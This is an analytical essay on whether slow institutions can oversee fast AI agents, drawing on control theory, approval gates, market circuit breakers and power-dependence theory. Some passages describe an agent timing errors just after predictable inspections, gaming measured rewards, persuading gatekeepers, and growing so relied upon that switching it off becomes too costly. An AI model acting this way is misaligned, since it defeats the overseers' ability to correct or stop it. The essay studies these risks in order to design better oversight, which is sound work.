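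Institutions often don't know their own delay, since a committee may take an hour over one case and three over the next. Ringh and colleagues report the limit for a fixed linear controller (one whose response is proportional and doesn't change over time) that must work at every delay from zero up to some maximum. For a system with one growing error, that maximum must be below 2/a. In the example, this is about 173 minutes, twice the limit for simple reaction but still much less than a day.

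Even a well-designed predictor magnifies measurement errors. Leong and Doyle show that, whatever the controller does, it magnifies them in the worst case by at least e^(aτ), which is exactly how much an error grows during the delay. This factor is 2 for a delay of one doubling time, 4 for two, and 17 million for the overseer who answers after a day. To keep the system within one unit of its set point, that overseer would have to measure it to within about one seventeen-millionth of a unit.

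Leong and Doyle illustrate the result with a stick balanced on the hand. A shorter stick falls faster, so it has a higher growth rate and is harder to balance. With a delay of 0.3 seconds for human vision and thought, their formula gives a magnification of at least 2.6 for a stick about a metre and a half long, and at least 6.7 for one a quarter as long. *Stability, Delays and Multiple Characteristic Roots in Dynamical Systems* (2021) gives a related limit for a controller that reacts only to a pendulum's angle and how fast the angle is changing. Such a controller can tolerate a delay of up to √(2l/g), where l is the pendulum's length and g is gravitational acceleration. That is 0.45 seconds for a length of one metre but only 0.23 seconds for 25 centimetres, which is quicker than a person can react.

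A prediction also depends on its model. Davison and Tonita (2005) show that a delay in the sensor puts a fundamental limit on how well a feedback loop can cope with an inaccurate model. If an overseer believes that errors double every 60 minutes when they really double every 55, his prediction for an hour ahead is about 6 per cent too low, which a reasonable margin would cover. For a day ahead, the true error is more than four times his prediction. He also cannot predict new events, and a mistake made just after the last measurement grows for the whole delay before any correction can reach it.

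AI systems could help an institution make forecasts, which may be enough when errors grow slowly. If errors grow quickly, shortening the delay helps much more than improving the forecast.

### One bit an hour

The data-rate theorem shows that slow institutions need little information to control a single growing error. If they fail to control one, it isn't because they can't take in enough information.

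Suppose an overseer knows that an error is between −1 and 1. An hour later it has doubled, so it is between −2 and 2. The overseer then receives one bit, which indicates whether the error is positive or negative. If it is positive, it is between 0 and 2, so the overseer subtracts 1 and it is between −1 and 1 again. One bit an hour is exactly enough to keep up with an error that doubles every hour, and a slightly higher rate leaves room for new disturbances.

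Tatikonda and Mitter proved a general version of the theorem, according to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019). Nair and Evans (2005) covered systems with random disturbances in *Stabilizability of stochastic linear systems with finite feedback data rates*. In both versions, no method of coding and control can stabilise a linear system if the data rate is below a minimum that depends only on how fast the system's errors grow. If errors grow by a factor of A each step, the minimum is log₂ A bits per step.

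Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, found that if a controller receives one message at each step, the minimum number of possible messages needed to stabilise the system is the smallest whole number larger than A, the factor by which errors grow per step. Errors that double every hour multiply by 1.98 in 59 minutes, so one yes-or-no answer every 59 minutes is enough to stabilise the system.

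Slow feedback won't steer the system very well. If each disturbance has a maximum size, the error in the scheme settles within about 87 times that size when an answer comes every 59 minutes. With an answer every half-hour, it settles within about 3.4 times the largest half-hourly disturbance. Even half-hourly answers require only two bits an hour, far less than the average worker takes in by Barak and Edelman's estimate.

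Kostina and colleagues also prove that a constant delay does not change the number of messages required. But each step of delay multiplies the error by A, so latency becomes a problem long before bandwidth does. A ministry that receives a thousand pages about an AI system every month has plenty of information, but gets it a month late.

This is less reassuring for overseers with many agents, for two reasons. First, each separate growing error adds to the minimum feedback rate. If a thousand copies of an agent each make their own mistake and each mistake doubles every hour, the overseer needs to send a little over a thousand bits an hour, or a yes-or-no answer about every 3.6 seconds. A large office could do that, but a single official would find it exhausting. Second, the theorem assumes that somebody knows the exact state of the system and sends the most useful bit. In an organisation, finding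 which of ten thousand log entries matters can take much longer than reading the answer.

Overseers can also save effort by asking for reports only when something needs attention. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) studies controllers that receive messages this way instead of at fixed times. When there is one growing error and no outside disturbances, its method works at a long-run data rate no higher than the theoretical minimum.

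### Fewer things to correct

The data-rate theorem is about how fast errors grow. In the 1950s, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated a more general limit, which concerns how many different things can go wrong. He used "variety" to mean the number of distinct states something can take. His law of requisite variety holds that a controller can keep outcomes steady only if it has enough variety to counter the variety of the disturbances.

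Suppose a system can suffer 12 disturbances and its controller has 4 responses. Suppose also that under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. At most 4 disturbances can then share an outcome, one for each response, so the 12 disturbances must lead to at least 12 ÷ 4 = 3 different outcomes. If only one outcome is acceptable, the controller needs at least 12 responses.

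An institution can meet this requirement by hiring specialists, writing more rules or buying AI tools, which give it more responses. It can also reduce the variety of actions open to the AI system. An agent that chooses between ten actions at each of six steps has a million possible courses of action. If its overseer allows only two actions at each step, it has 64, which one person could review in an afternoon. This is why it helps to limit which programs an agent can run, which accounts it can pay and which networks it can reach.

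Limits can also slow the growth of errors. If a company lets an agent spend at most £1,000 a day, a day's delay in correcting an error will cost it no more than £1,000 in payments, however fast the agent acts. Trading halts and permission steps use the same idea. But every limit makes the agent less useful, and a company will be tempted to loosen its limits if its competitors allow their agents to do more.

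Ashby's law is less strict than it sounds, because it assumes that different faults need different responses, and often they don't. Turning off a machine produces nearly the same outcome for thousands of different faults, so a controller with only that response can handle all of them, provided that it notices the fault in time and that "off" is an acceptable state. A company can turn off an agent that drafts advertisements whenever it likes, but it would be much harder to turn off the agents that run a hospital's supplies.

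### Pace layers

The writer Stewart Brand has applied a similar idea to whole societies. He divides civilisation into six "pace layers". From fastest to slowest, they are fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. According to the original caption to his diagram, reproduced in Long Now (2015), the fast layers innovate and the slow ones stabilise. In the essay *Pace Layering*, Brand writes that the layers provide "corrective, stabilizing feedback" at many levels.

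If this is generally true, speed alone is little threat to slow institutions. Governance has always been slower than commerce, and in Brand's account it is meant to be slower.

Brand's book, quoted on the web page *pace layers*, gives the example of a forest. The crown of a tree limits what a needle can do, the stand of trees limits the crown, and the forest limits the stand. New features still spread upwards, because individual trees compete and their lineages evolve.

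Others doubt that the picture makes any definite claim. According to The Interval's *Pace Layers Thinking*, Brand joked that his diagram was "a data free document". The science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling, in *Pace Layers*, uses the idea but says that nobody could falsify or quantify it. If "slow layers constrain fast ones" means only that connected things change at different speeds, it is a description and gives no reassurance about AI.

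Control theory suggests a way to test the idea that slow layers constrain fast ones. A slow layer constrains a fast one if the fast layer can't get around it, and if disturbances in the fast layer either fade or reach a limit before the slow layer has to respond. A tree's needles ordinarily meet both conditions, since they can't leave the crown and when one dies another grows. They don't meet them in a fire, because the flames spread from tree to tree and can destroy in an afternoon a stand that took a century to grow.

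Slow layers of a society also have mixed success in constraining faster ones. Traffic law constrains drivers quite well, since most bad driving ends with the journey and nobody can drive far without using roads. The late court ruling on Uber constrained the company afterwards but could not undo its years of growth. Commerce, a fast layer, has warmed the climate, the slowest layer, within two centuries.

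Brand's claim is therefore true of some pairs of layers at some times. Whether it holds for governments and AI agents depends on what the agents are doing. Governance is traditionally the slower layer, but that alone does not make the claim true.

### When the system watches its controller

All the results above assume that the system follows fixed rules. In the equation, the growth rate a stays the same whatever gain the overseer chooses, and a stick falls the same way whether or not its owner is watching. But an AI agent may be able to model its overseer and change its behaviour accordingly.

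Suppose an overseer inspects a system every day at noon, and errors double in size every hour. An accidental error can start at any time, so on average it starts 12 hours before the next inspection and grows about 4,000 times larger in that time. An agent that knows the schedule can start an error just after noon, giving it nearly 24 hours to grow about 17 million times larger. The agent gains this extra time because the inspections are predictable, even though they are as frequent as before.

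An agent doesn't have to be hostile to distort what the overseer measures. Developers often train agents by rewarding measured results, so an agent may learn to improve the measurement instead of the work. Feedback then misleads the overseer, who corrects a figure that no longer has much to do with what is going on. If the overseer relies on prediction, the e^(aτ) factor magnifies this distortion as much as it would an accidental error.

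Some guarantees in control theory hold for every possible sequence of disturbances up to a certain size, including one picked by an enemy. The simplest scheme in Kostina and colleagues, which assumes that disturbances have a known maximum, has this kind of guarantee. If an institution can reliably limit how much an agent does in an hour, it does not need to know the agent's intentions. But the guarantee no longer holds if the agent can raise the limit, falsify the measurement or find an action that the limit doesn't cover.

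Researchers disagree about how widely this reply applies. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) quotes the control engineer Chong, who describes the AI control problem as "one of controlling controllers" and thinks it is not so different in principle from the problems in control textbooks. Yampolskiy himself argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He reports general agreement that restricted environments, off switches and trip wires are at best temporary measures against a superintelligence. However, he deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, which would be far more capable than an agent that handles invoices.

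An overseer of present agents can at least inspect them at random times. An agent then cannot predict when it will have a whole day before the next inspection, so the expected damage from a deliberate error falls closer to that from an accidental one. This works only while the agent cannot find out the times in advance, and companies are now giving agents access to their calendars and email, which could reveal them.

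## Making fast agents wait for permission

Feedback corrects an agent after it has acted, so a slow overseer is always catching up. A gate, by contrast, is a step that an agent cannot complete until someone or something outside its control permits it, as when a bank holds a large payment until a second employee signs. The overseer can take time to decide because the gated action does not happen while the agent waits.

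An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 8,640 actions a day if it never needs permission. If every tenth action needs permission from an overseer who takes an hour to respond, ten actions take an hour and 100 seconds, and the agent completes only about 233 a day. An agent a thousand times faster would complete 240 with the same overseer.

### The slow tenth

Amdahl's law puts a number on how much a slow step holds back the whole job. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

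1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the earlier example, where nine-tenths of a job became a thousand times faster, the whole job becomes about 9.9 times faster. If the job used to take 100 hours, the agent's part now takes about five minutes, while people still need ten hours to read, question and approve. An agent a million times faster than people would save only about five more minutes.

The same formula shows why companies find gates frustrating. If the human share of the job falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the speed-up rises from ten times to 91 times. Once the agent is fast, nearly all the remaining gain comes from removing people from the job.

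Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size, but an agent can also use its speed to do more, as Gustafson's law describes. If it works for 90 hours and people still spend ten hours on review, it can do 90,000 hours' worth of human work in that time, and total output rises about 900 times. A gate delays each action that needs approval but does not limit how much work arrives for review, so the ten hours of review that used to cover 90 hours of work would have to cover 90,000.

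### A simulation with ten gates

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated how gates affect agents of differing intelligence. Each agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time, and it can test some of them only after confirming others. The digital version has 100 real hypotheses, ten of which the agent has already confirmed, and 900 that lead nowhere. Each test takes one unit of time for every agent, and intelligence affects only which hypothesis the agent tests next. A superintelligent agent picks the best available hypothesis 90 per cent of the time and at random otherwise, while an ordinary agent picks the best one 10 per cent of the time.

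This design limits how much intelligence can help. If an agent picks the best hypothesis with probability β, and a fraction r of the available hypotheses are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

β + (1 − β)r

When one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, that chance is 90.1 per cent for the superintelligent agent and 10.9 per cent for the ordinary one, so the superintelligent agent should make its next discovery about 8.3 times sooner. When half are productive, even random picks often succeed, and the advantage falls to only 1.7 times. As r approaches zero, the advantage approaches nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), and it can't go higher however hard the problem is.

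Luuk then placed gates at the ten hypotheses that the most others depended on. Testing one of these took 20 units of time instead of one. He also ran a physical version to reflect how slow laboratory experiments are. In that version, an ordinary test took 100 units and a gated test took 500. The table gives the average time, over 100 runs, for an agent to make every gain available to it.

| Setting | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Advantage |
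|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no gates | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, ten gates | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no gates | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, ten gates | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Luuk concludes that gates slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. In the digital setting, gates made the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the ordinary agent only 1.6 times as long. But they added about 41 units of time to the superintelligent agent's total and 56 to the ordinary agent's. The superintelligent agent's speed advantage shrinks mostly because a similar delay lengthens a short job proportionally more than a long one, which is Amdahl's law again. Gates don't reverse that advantage, since the superintelligent agent finishes sooner with them than the ordinary agent does without them.

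Luuk assumes that the gates in the simulation work, so no agent can avoid one or talk its way through. The gates never refuse anything, so the simulation measures only how much an agent loses by waiting and leaves out the overseer's judgement. Luuk says that it is not an empirical model of deployed AI systems. He also concedes that where everything is digital, as with machine-speed money transfers, an agent may gain control and use it before anyone can respond. His remedy is to "put physics in the loop" by requiring a physical step, such as turning a key, before the most dangerous digital actions.

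### The flash crash

Real gates have to handle programs and people that behave unexpectedly. Financial markets have put gates in front of very fast machines for years, but people have sometimes discovered that a gate was missing only after something went wrong.

On 6 May 2010, American markets handled more than 17 million trades in listed shares between two and three in the afternoon. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, gave Congress this figure in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*. An official who spent one second approving each trade would have needed more than six months, working nonstop, to approve them all.

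According to the official account quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so heavier trading made it sell faster. According to *Causes of the May 6th "flash crash"*, a post on the blog Practical Stock Investing, this sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of about the same size, in which people did part of the work, took five hours.

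By 2:45:28 the contract had fallen 5.1 per cent, and outstanding buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed, and the contract recovered its loss within 23 minutes.

Many individual shares went on falling because nothing stopped trading across the whole market. Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, fell about 37 per cent, and one share that had opened above $40 traded for a penny. A rule for halting the whole market had existed since 1988 but had been triggered only once, in 1997, according to Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC approves new circuit breakers to control market volatility* (2012). On 6 May the Dow Jones index fell by as much as 9.16 per cent, which was not quite enough to trigger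 the halt.

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60 per cent away from the last price before 2:40. Schapiro said this affected 286 securities. The cutoff was arbitrary, since someone who had bought a share at 59 per cent below its earlier price could keep it, but the exchanges could still cancel the trades that met it.

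The regulators took much longer to find out what had happened. In the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, SEC adviser Berman (2010) explains that every exchange kept its data in its own format, so a dedicated team needed three months to put the share data together. A trading program that acts once every millisecond is nearly eight billion times faster than a regulator that takes three months to respond.

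### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital had no working control to stop a faulty program from sending orders to the market. It had installed new code incorrectly, which brought an old, defective function back into use. According to the SEC (2013), the program could not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In the first 45 minutes of trading it sent over 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and eventually lost over $460 million, or about $10 million for each of those minutes.

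A simple gate could have stopped most of this. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the program with the orders entering it, and for not linking the account that received the shares to automatic limits on the firm's total exposure. A control that counted 212 orders going in and thousands coming out would have had to act within a second or two, faster than any manager could, but it would not have needed to understand the fault.

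Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that identified an error. The law firm WilmerHale's summary of the case, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, explains that Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and that staff generally didn't review them when they arrived.

The losses took Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). A group of investors rescued it, and it later merged with a competitor, as Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports. The SEC's $12 million penalty came more than 14 months after the event and was tiny compared with the loss. This was the first time the SEC had enforced its 2010 market access rule, which requires firms to put risk controls on their connection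 to the market. The fine couldn't undo the losses, but other firms could learn from it which controls the SEC expected them to have.

### Halts and price bands

After the flash crash, the SEC and the exchanges built controls that work as fast as the trading machines. Within five weeks, the SEC said it would halt trading in any of a group of large companies' shares if the price moved 10 per cent in five minutes. *SEC administers a flash crash antidote* (Barr, 2010) reported the news and opened by saying that there would never be another flash crash, at least not quite like that one. SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* recounts that the SEC also banned stub quotes in November 2010. These were placeholder offers, sometimes to buy at a penny, that nobody expected to be used, but they were used when the real buyers disappeared.

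A single mistaken trade could set off a simple halt, so the exchanges replaced it with price bands, under which their computers reject any trade too far from the average price of the last five minutes. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* puts the limits at 5 per cent for large companies' shares and 10 per cent for most others. If nobody can trade inside the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes, according to Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility*. Mistaken orders now usually just fail, and prices still adjust to a real change in a company's value after a pause.

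The rule-making was slow. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), the exchanges filed their plan for the bands in April 2011, and the SEC approved it in 2012. At the same time, the SEC approved a new market-wide halt, which stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent. That halt remained a pilot until the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022) made it permanent, nearly twelve years after the crash.

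### Do halts work?

The five-second pause in 2010 is the most striking evidence that they do. The official report, as quoted in Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010), found that the pressure to sell eased during the pause and more buyers came forward. The mutual fund company's program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the end of its selling can't explain why the price turned. But this is one event, and the price might have turned at about that time anyway.

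Kirilenko and colleagues want more pauses of this kind, each followed by an auction to restart trading. They found that the fastest traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. A pause briefly prevents this. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short if important news broke.

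Pauses can do harm when they are not coordinated. Berman's team interviewed trading firms and learned that many had their own automatic pauses, which began at different times and in different ways. Each firm had a sensible reason to stop, since its staff could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real, but together the pauses removed the buyers. Procter & Gamble was already down 23 per cent when it fell another 13 points within a minute, because buyers across the whole market did not put up about $25 million for its shares. Schapiro raised a similar worry about the New York Stock Exchange, which slowed trading in falling shares so that a human dealer could look for buyers. Some people thought the slowdown sent orders to other exchanges that had fewer buyers, although the firms Berman's team later interviewed said it had not stopped them from trading.

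China tried a market-wide halt in January 2016. A 5 per cent fall in a main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. On the scheme's fourth day, the market closed less than half an hour after opening, and regulators suspended the scheme that night. A common explanation is that traders who saw a halt coming hurried to sell before it. In America, the market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, and the S&P 500 ended each of those days between 5 and 12 per cent lower.

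This is mixed evidence that halts improve prices, but much better evidence that institutions have power over trading machines, because trading did stop each time. Even in China, where the halt may have made the panic worse, the machines stopped trading, and the regulators could withdraw the halt when they decided it had been a mistake.

### How regulators kept power

The regulators were never nearly as fast as the trading programs. They decided slowly and in advance when trading should stop, and the exchanges' computers applied that decision in a fraction of a second. Regulators and exchanges relied on slower tools for whatever got through. Exchanges could cancel trades, because a trade is an entry in records that exchanges and clearing houses keep. The SEC could fine a firm and suspend or revoke the registration that a broker needs to do business.

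This is the strongest example so far for the hopeful view that slow institutions can govern much faster agents, since trading programs act billions of times faster than their regulators. But trading programs are easy to govern. They can do little except send orders to an exchange, and no order takes effect until the exchange's computer matches it with another. An AI agent that can write software, send emails and make payments has many ways to affect the world, and most of them don't pass through any single computer that a regulator can write rules for. Trading firms also want to stay in business, so the threat of losing a licence influences how they build their programs. And the flash crash largely faded by itself. If it had kept growing, a regulator that took three months to understand it would have been too late to save the market.

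Machine-enforced rules also have to state in advance what counts as trouble. A 10 per cent fall is easy to define and measure. It would be much harder to write a rule that stops an AI agent when its research project has become dangerous, or when its emails have become misleading.

### Making speed worth less

Halts stop fast traders for a while. Other gates let them carry on but take away most of what they gain by being fast.

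An exchange speed bump delays every incoming order by a fixed, very short time. The American exchange IEX sends orders through a coil of optical fibre about 38 miles long, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. A person wouldn't notice the delay, but it gives the exchange time to update certain prices before a fast trader can take advantage of old ones.

Exchanges usually handle orders one at a time in order of arrival, so a trader who is a millionth of a second ahead wins the whole trade. In a 2015 paper on what they called the high-frequency trading arms race, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied brief gaps between the price of the E-Mini and the price of a fund that follows the same index. The typical gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Traders' heavy spending on speed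 had only raised the speed needed to earn that profit.

They proposed frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange collects all the orders that arrive in, say, a tenth of a second, treats them as simultaneous, and matches them at a single price. A trader who is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than another then gains only if news breaks in the last ten-thousandth of a second before the auction closes, when he can get his order in and the slower trader can't. That window is a thousandth of the interval, so 999 times out of 1,000 his speed gives him no advantage and the two have to compete on price.

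A tenth of a second is far too short for human judgement, so batch auctions put fast machines on a level with slightly slower machines, not with people. But batching also works over longer periods, and slow institutions already use it. If a planning committee meets once a month, a developer whose AI agent writes an application in a minute gets an answer on the same day as one who spent three weeks on it. Batching doesn't limit volume, though. The agent could submit a thousand applications for the same meeting, so the committee would need a fee or a limit per applicant to keep its agenda readable.

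### Locks and keys

Some gates require a person to do something by hand, and the best-known examples are on nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s, the United States has fitted many of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. The soldiers who guard the weapon don't have the code, so stealing the weapon or taking over the base is not enough to use it.

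Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In the underground control centres for American land-based missiles, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

These gates carry a risk, because a lock that prevents an unauthorised launch might also delay an authorised one in a war. Governments accept that risk because nobody can undo a nuclear explosion. No American nuclear weapon has ever exploded without authorisation. That record is encouraging, but we can't tell from it how much the locks contributed, since training, guards and luck have also played a part.

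Physical gates suit AI agents because an agent has no hands to turn a key, and running a thousand copies of it doesn't change that. Luuk names physical keys and multi-person authorisation as examples of the design he recommends. For now, much of the physical world has gates of this kind by default, but only because its equipment is old. Each will disappear when a company replaces that equipment, for example by swapping a valve that someone has to turn by hand for one that a program can open. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, argued that building AI into physical systems will take decades because companies replace their equipment slowly.

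Requiring two people to turn keys is practical only for rare decisions. A country can keep two officers on duty day and night in case of a launch order, but it could not have two people turn keys for every payment its companies' agents make.

### Approval without scrutiny

Approval gates probably fail most often because the reviewer stops looking at the requests. Suppose a company's agents send 2,000 requests a day to one reviewer. In an eight-hour day, he has about 14 seconds for each. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, he can approve everything and still be right 99.9 per cent of the time, and nobody will complain about delays. Every action then has human approval, but the review only delays the agents briefly and stops none of the harmful requests.

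Knight's emails are a small example of the same problem. The information reached people in time, but in 97 messages that they had no particular reason to read. The SEC also found that when Knight reviewed its controls, it mostly listed the ones it had and checked that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the program itself went wrong. A company can pass that kind of review every year and still be unprepared for such a failure.

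Adding approval gates can make review worse, because each one uses up reviewers' attention. A reviewer who sees 20 requests in an eight-hour day has 24 minutes for each and may well find the harmful one. So it is better to let agents do harmless things freely and require approval only for the few steps that could cause serious damage. An institution can also test its reviewers. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff check, which keeps the staff alert and shows how many weapons they miss. A company could send its reviewers fake harmful requests, and if they approved most of them, it would know that its gate was delaying harmful actions but not reliably stopping them.

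A second reviewer helps if he makes up his own mind. If each of two people wrongly approves one harmful request in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve only one in a hundred. If the second signs because the first has already signed, or if both read the same misleading summary, they will still both approve close to one in ten. Polling the controllers separately before a rocket launch is useful because each watches different instruments.

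### Persuaded gatekeepers

An agent may also persuade a careful gatekeeper to permit something he should refuse. Because it works much faster than he does, it can prepare an answer to every objection he might raise. He may depend on it for the facts, too, if the request rests on ten thousand pages that only the agent has read.

Luuk accepts that AI systems may be able to manipulate people, but argues that persuasion matters only if it quickly turns into control over something important. A well-designed institution divides powers among several people, confirms identities through a separate channel, and keeps records that others can inspect. An agent would have to persuade several people with different duties, any of whom could raise the alarm. Luuk admits that more attempts can make a weak system fail faster.

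Dividing duties between a finance director and an auditor can help against deception, because a lie that works on one may not work on the other. It helps less when an agent honestly but wrongly believes that its plan is safe and makes a case that seems sound to everyone, because the director and the auditor may both agree for the same reasons. The division then helps only if at least one of them can check the plan without relying on the agent.

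### Harm without a forbidden step

Gates check particular steps, so they miss harm that builds up from steps that need no permission. In 2010, the mutual fund company was allowed to sell its contracts and other firms were allowed to stop buying. Nearly all of Knight's 4 million orders would have looked ordinary individually. The damage came from the total, so the SEC wanted Knight to limit its overall exposure as well as check single orders.

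With AI agents, it is harder to know which total to limit. A firm can add up the money its agents spend, but it can't easily add up the effect of a million polite emails or of small changes to a thousand programs.

Some people are more pessimistic. They think that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that would let an agent take control of it, and that a superintelligent agent would find that flaw. Luuk calls this the universal exploitability premise. He agrees that if it is true, restricting what agents can do is ultimately futile, and safety depends on giving them the right goals. But he denies that it follows from superintelligence alone. The agent would have to find the flaw, get the information and access needed to use it, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could do all this depends on how people built the particular system.

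That seems right, so nobody can say in general whether gates hold. A company can have excellent gates on its bank account and none on its email. Luuk's answer also helps least in purely digital systems, where all three steps could take seconds.

### What nobody can undo

The market regulators could tolerate some weak gates because they could correct mistakes afterwards. They let bad trades through on 6 May 2010 and cancelled many of them that evening. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the ability to prevent a disaster and the ability to recover from one as separate safeguards, and argues that even a civilisation-scale disaster is not existential if people keep or can restore what they need for a worthwhile future. The less an institution can recover from, the more gates it needs, because it has to get a decision right before the agent acts if it can't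 recover from a wrong one.

An institution can easily correct a harmful entry in a record it controls. Recovery is much harder once an agent has published private medical files, because no one can make readers forget them, and it is impossible if someone has died. Punishing the agent's owner later may discourage other owners, but it doesn't help the victim.

Review of such an action has to be far more reliable than people usually manage. Suppose a reviewer catches 99 out of every 100 harmful requests, an excellent record, and each miss is independent of the others. After 100 harmful requests, the chance that at least one has got through is about 63 per cent. Requiring approval from a second, equally good reviewer who judges independently lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. But fast agents may make 100 harmful requests in an afternoon, and after 10,000 the chance is back to about 63 per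 cent.

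## Who depends on whom

An institution that can't check everything an AI agent does can still threaten to switch it off. The force of this threat depends little on how fast the institution works, just as a landlord who takes a month to answer letters still has power over a tenant who has nowhere else to live.

### Power as the other side's need

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to describing power as something a person simply has. The same official may dominate a shopkeeper and obey a minister, so it means little to call him powerful without adding over whom. Emerson's theory has two equations for any two parties A and B, which can be people or groups:

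power of A over B = dependence of B on A

power of B over A = dependence of A on B

B depends more on A the more B wants something that A can provide or withhold, and less the more easily B can get it elsewhere. A builder who needs a loan depends heavily on a bank if it is the only one in town, less if there are three others, and not at all if he decides not to build.

When two sides depend heavily on each other, each still has great power over the other, as when a mine employs everyone in a village and can't find workers anywhere else. Emerson calls the difference between the two sides' power the power advantage, and the average of the two dependences the cohesion of the relationship. He gives no unit for dependence, so nobody can use the theory to calculate how much power a government has over an AI system, but it is useful for working out what would increase or reduce that power.

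### What each side needs

AI systems depend on many things that institutions control. They run on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling, spare parts and technicians. A cloud company can close an account, a grid operator can refuse a connection, and a government can ban chip exports.

However, as with late punishment, a threat to do any of this works only on someone who minds the loss. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the writer Guive Assadi says it doesn't make sense to give property rights to current systems such as Claude 4.5 Opus. He would give them to systems whose desires persist from one situation to another. If today's systems have no such desires, a government's threats work mainly on the companies that own them.

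Institutions' need for AI varies a lot. Anthropic says Claude writes most of the company's code, so losing Claude would slow the work enormously, though the company also needs people to review that code. The organisations the Korea Times described, which gain little strategic value from AI, could presumably give it up easily. Developers could also pause some training in 2026 without much harm, partly because customers don't yet rely on a model that is still in training.

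A company can depend very little on any one AI system and still depend heavily on AI. If it can move its work to another supplier's system in a day, it can credibly threaten to drop its current supplier. Being able to switch doesn't help if the same fault affects every supplier's system, or if every customer tries to switch at once and the other supplier has no spare computers.

### The price of switching off

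An institution that weighs costs against benefits will stop a system only if the harm it expects to prevent is greater than the cost of stopping:

probability of harm × size of harm > cost of stopping

Suppose a system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a harm of 1,000, in whatever unit the institution uses, so the expected harm is 50. The institution stops the system if stopping it means a loss of 10, but lets it run if stopping it means a loss of 200, although the danger is the same.

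The more an institution relies on an AI system, the more evidence it needs to justify stopping it. If stopping the system would do 10 units of damage and prevent a harm of 1,000 units, a 1 per cent chance of that harm is enough to justify stopping. If heavier reliance raises the damage from stopping to 200 units, the chance has to reach 20 per cent. Early warnings are usually weak, so an institution that relies heavily on a system will tend to wait for stronger evidence, and by then stopping may prevent less of the harm.

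An institution can lose the power to stop its AI agents without anyone deciding to give it up. Imagine a company that gives its agents one more job each month, and each job adds 10 to what the company would lose by stopping them. For the first four months, the company would stop its agents over a 5 per cent risk. In the fifth month, the loss from stopping them equals the expected loss from letting them run, and from the sixth month the company would let them run. Each new job may have been a sensible decision, and the managers may still believe they could switch the agents off whenever they liked.

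The company has less reason to stop the system when the harm falls on other people. If it would bear only a tenth of the harm, its own expected loss is 5, so it won't stop the system even when stopping costs 10. Fines and compensation can make the company take the harm to others into account.

The British Post Office's Horizon system shows how long an institution may keep a system that has done great harm. Horizon, an accounting program from Fujitsu, arrived in post office branches in 1999. It sometimes showed false shortfalls, and courts convicted more than 900 branch operators and staff in cases that relied on its figures. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon could have caused such shortfalls, but the Post Office was still using it five years later. The judge thought the latest version much more reliable than the earlier ones, so the expected harm had fallen.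 But thousands of branches could not have traded without Horizon, and the project to replace it was years late. It was this hard to replace even though it was ordinary software that played no active part in making it so.

### Getting the threat back

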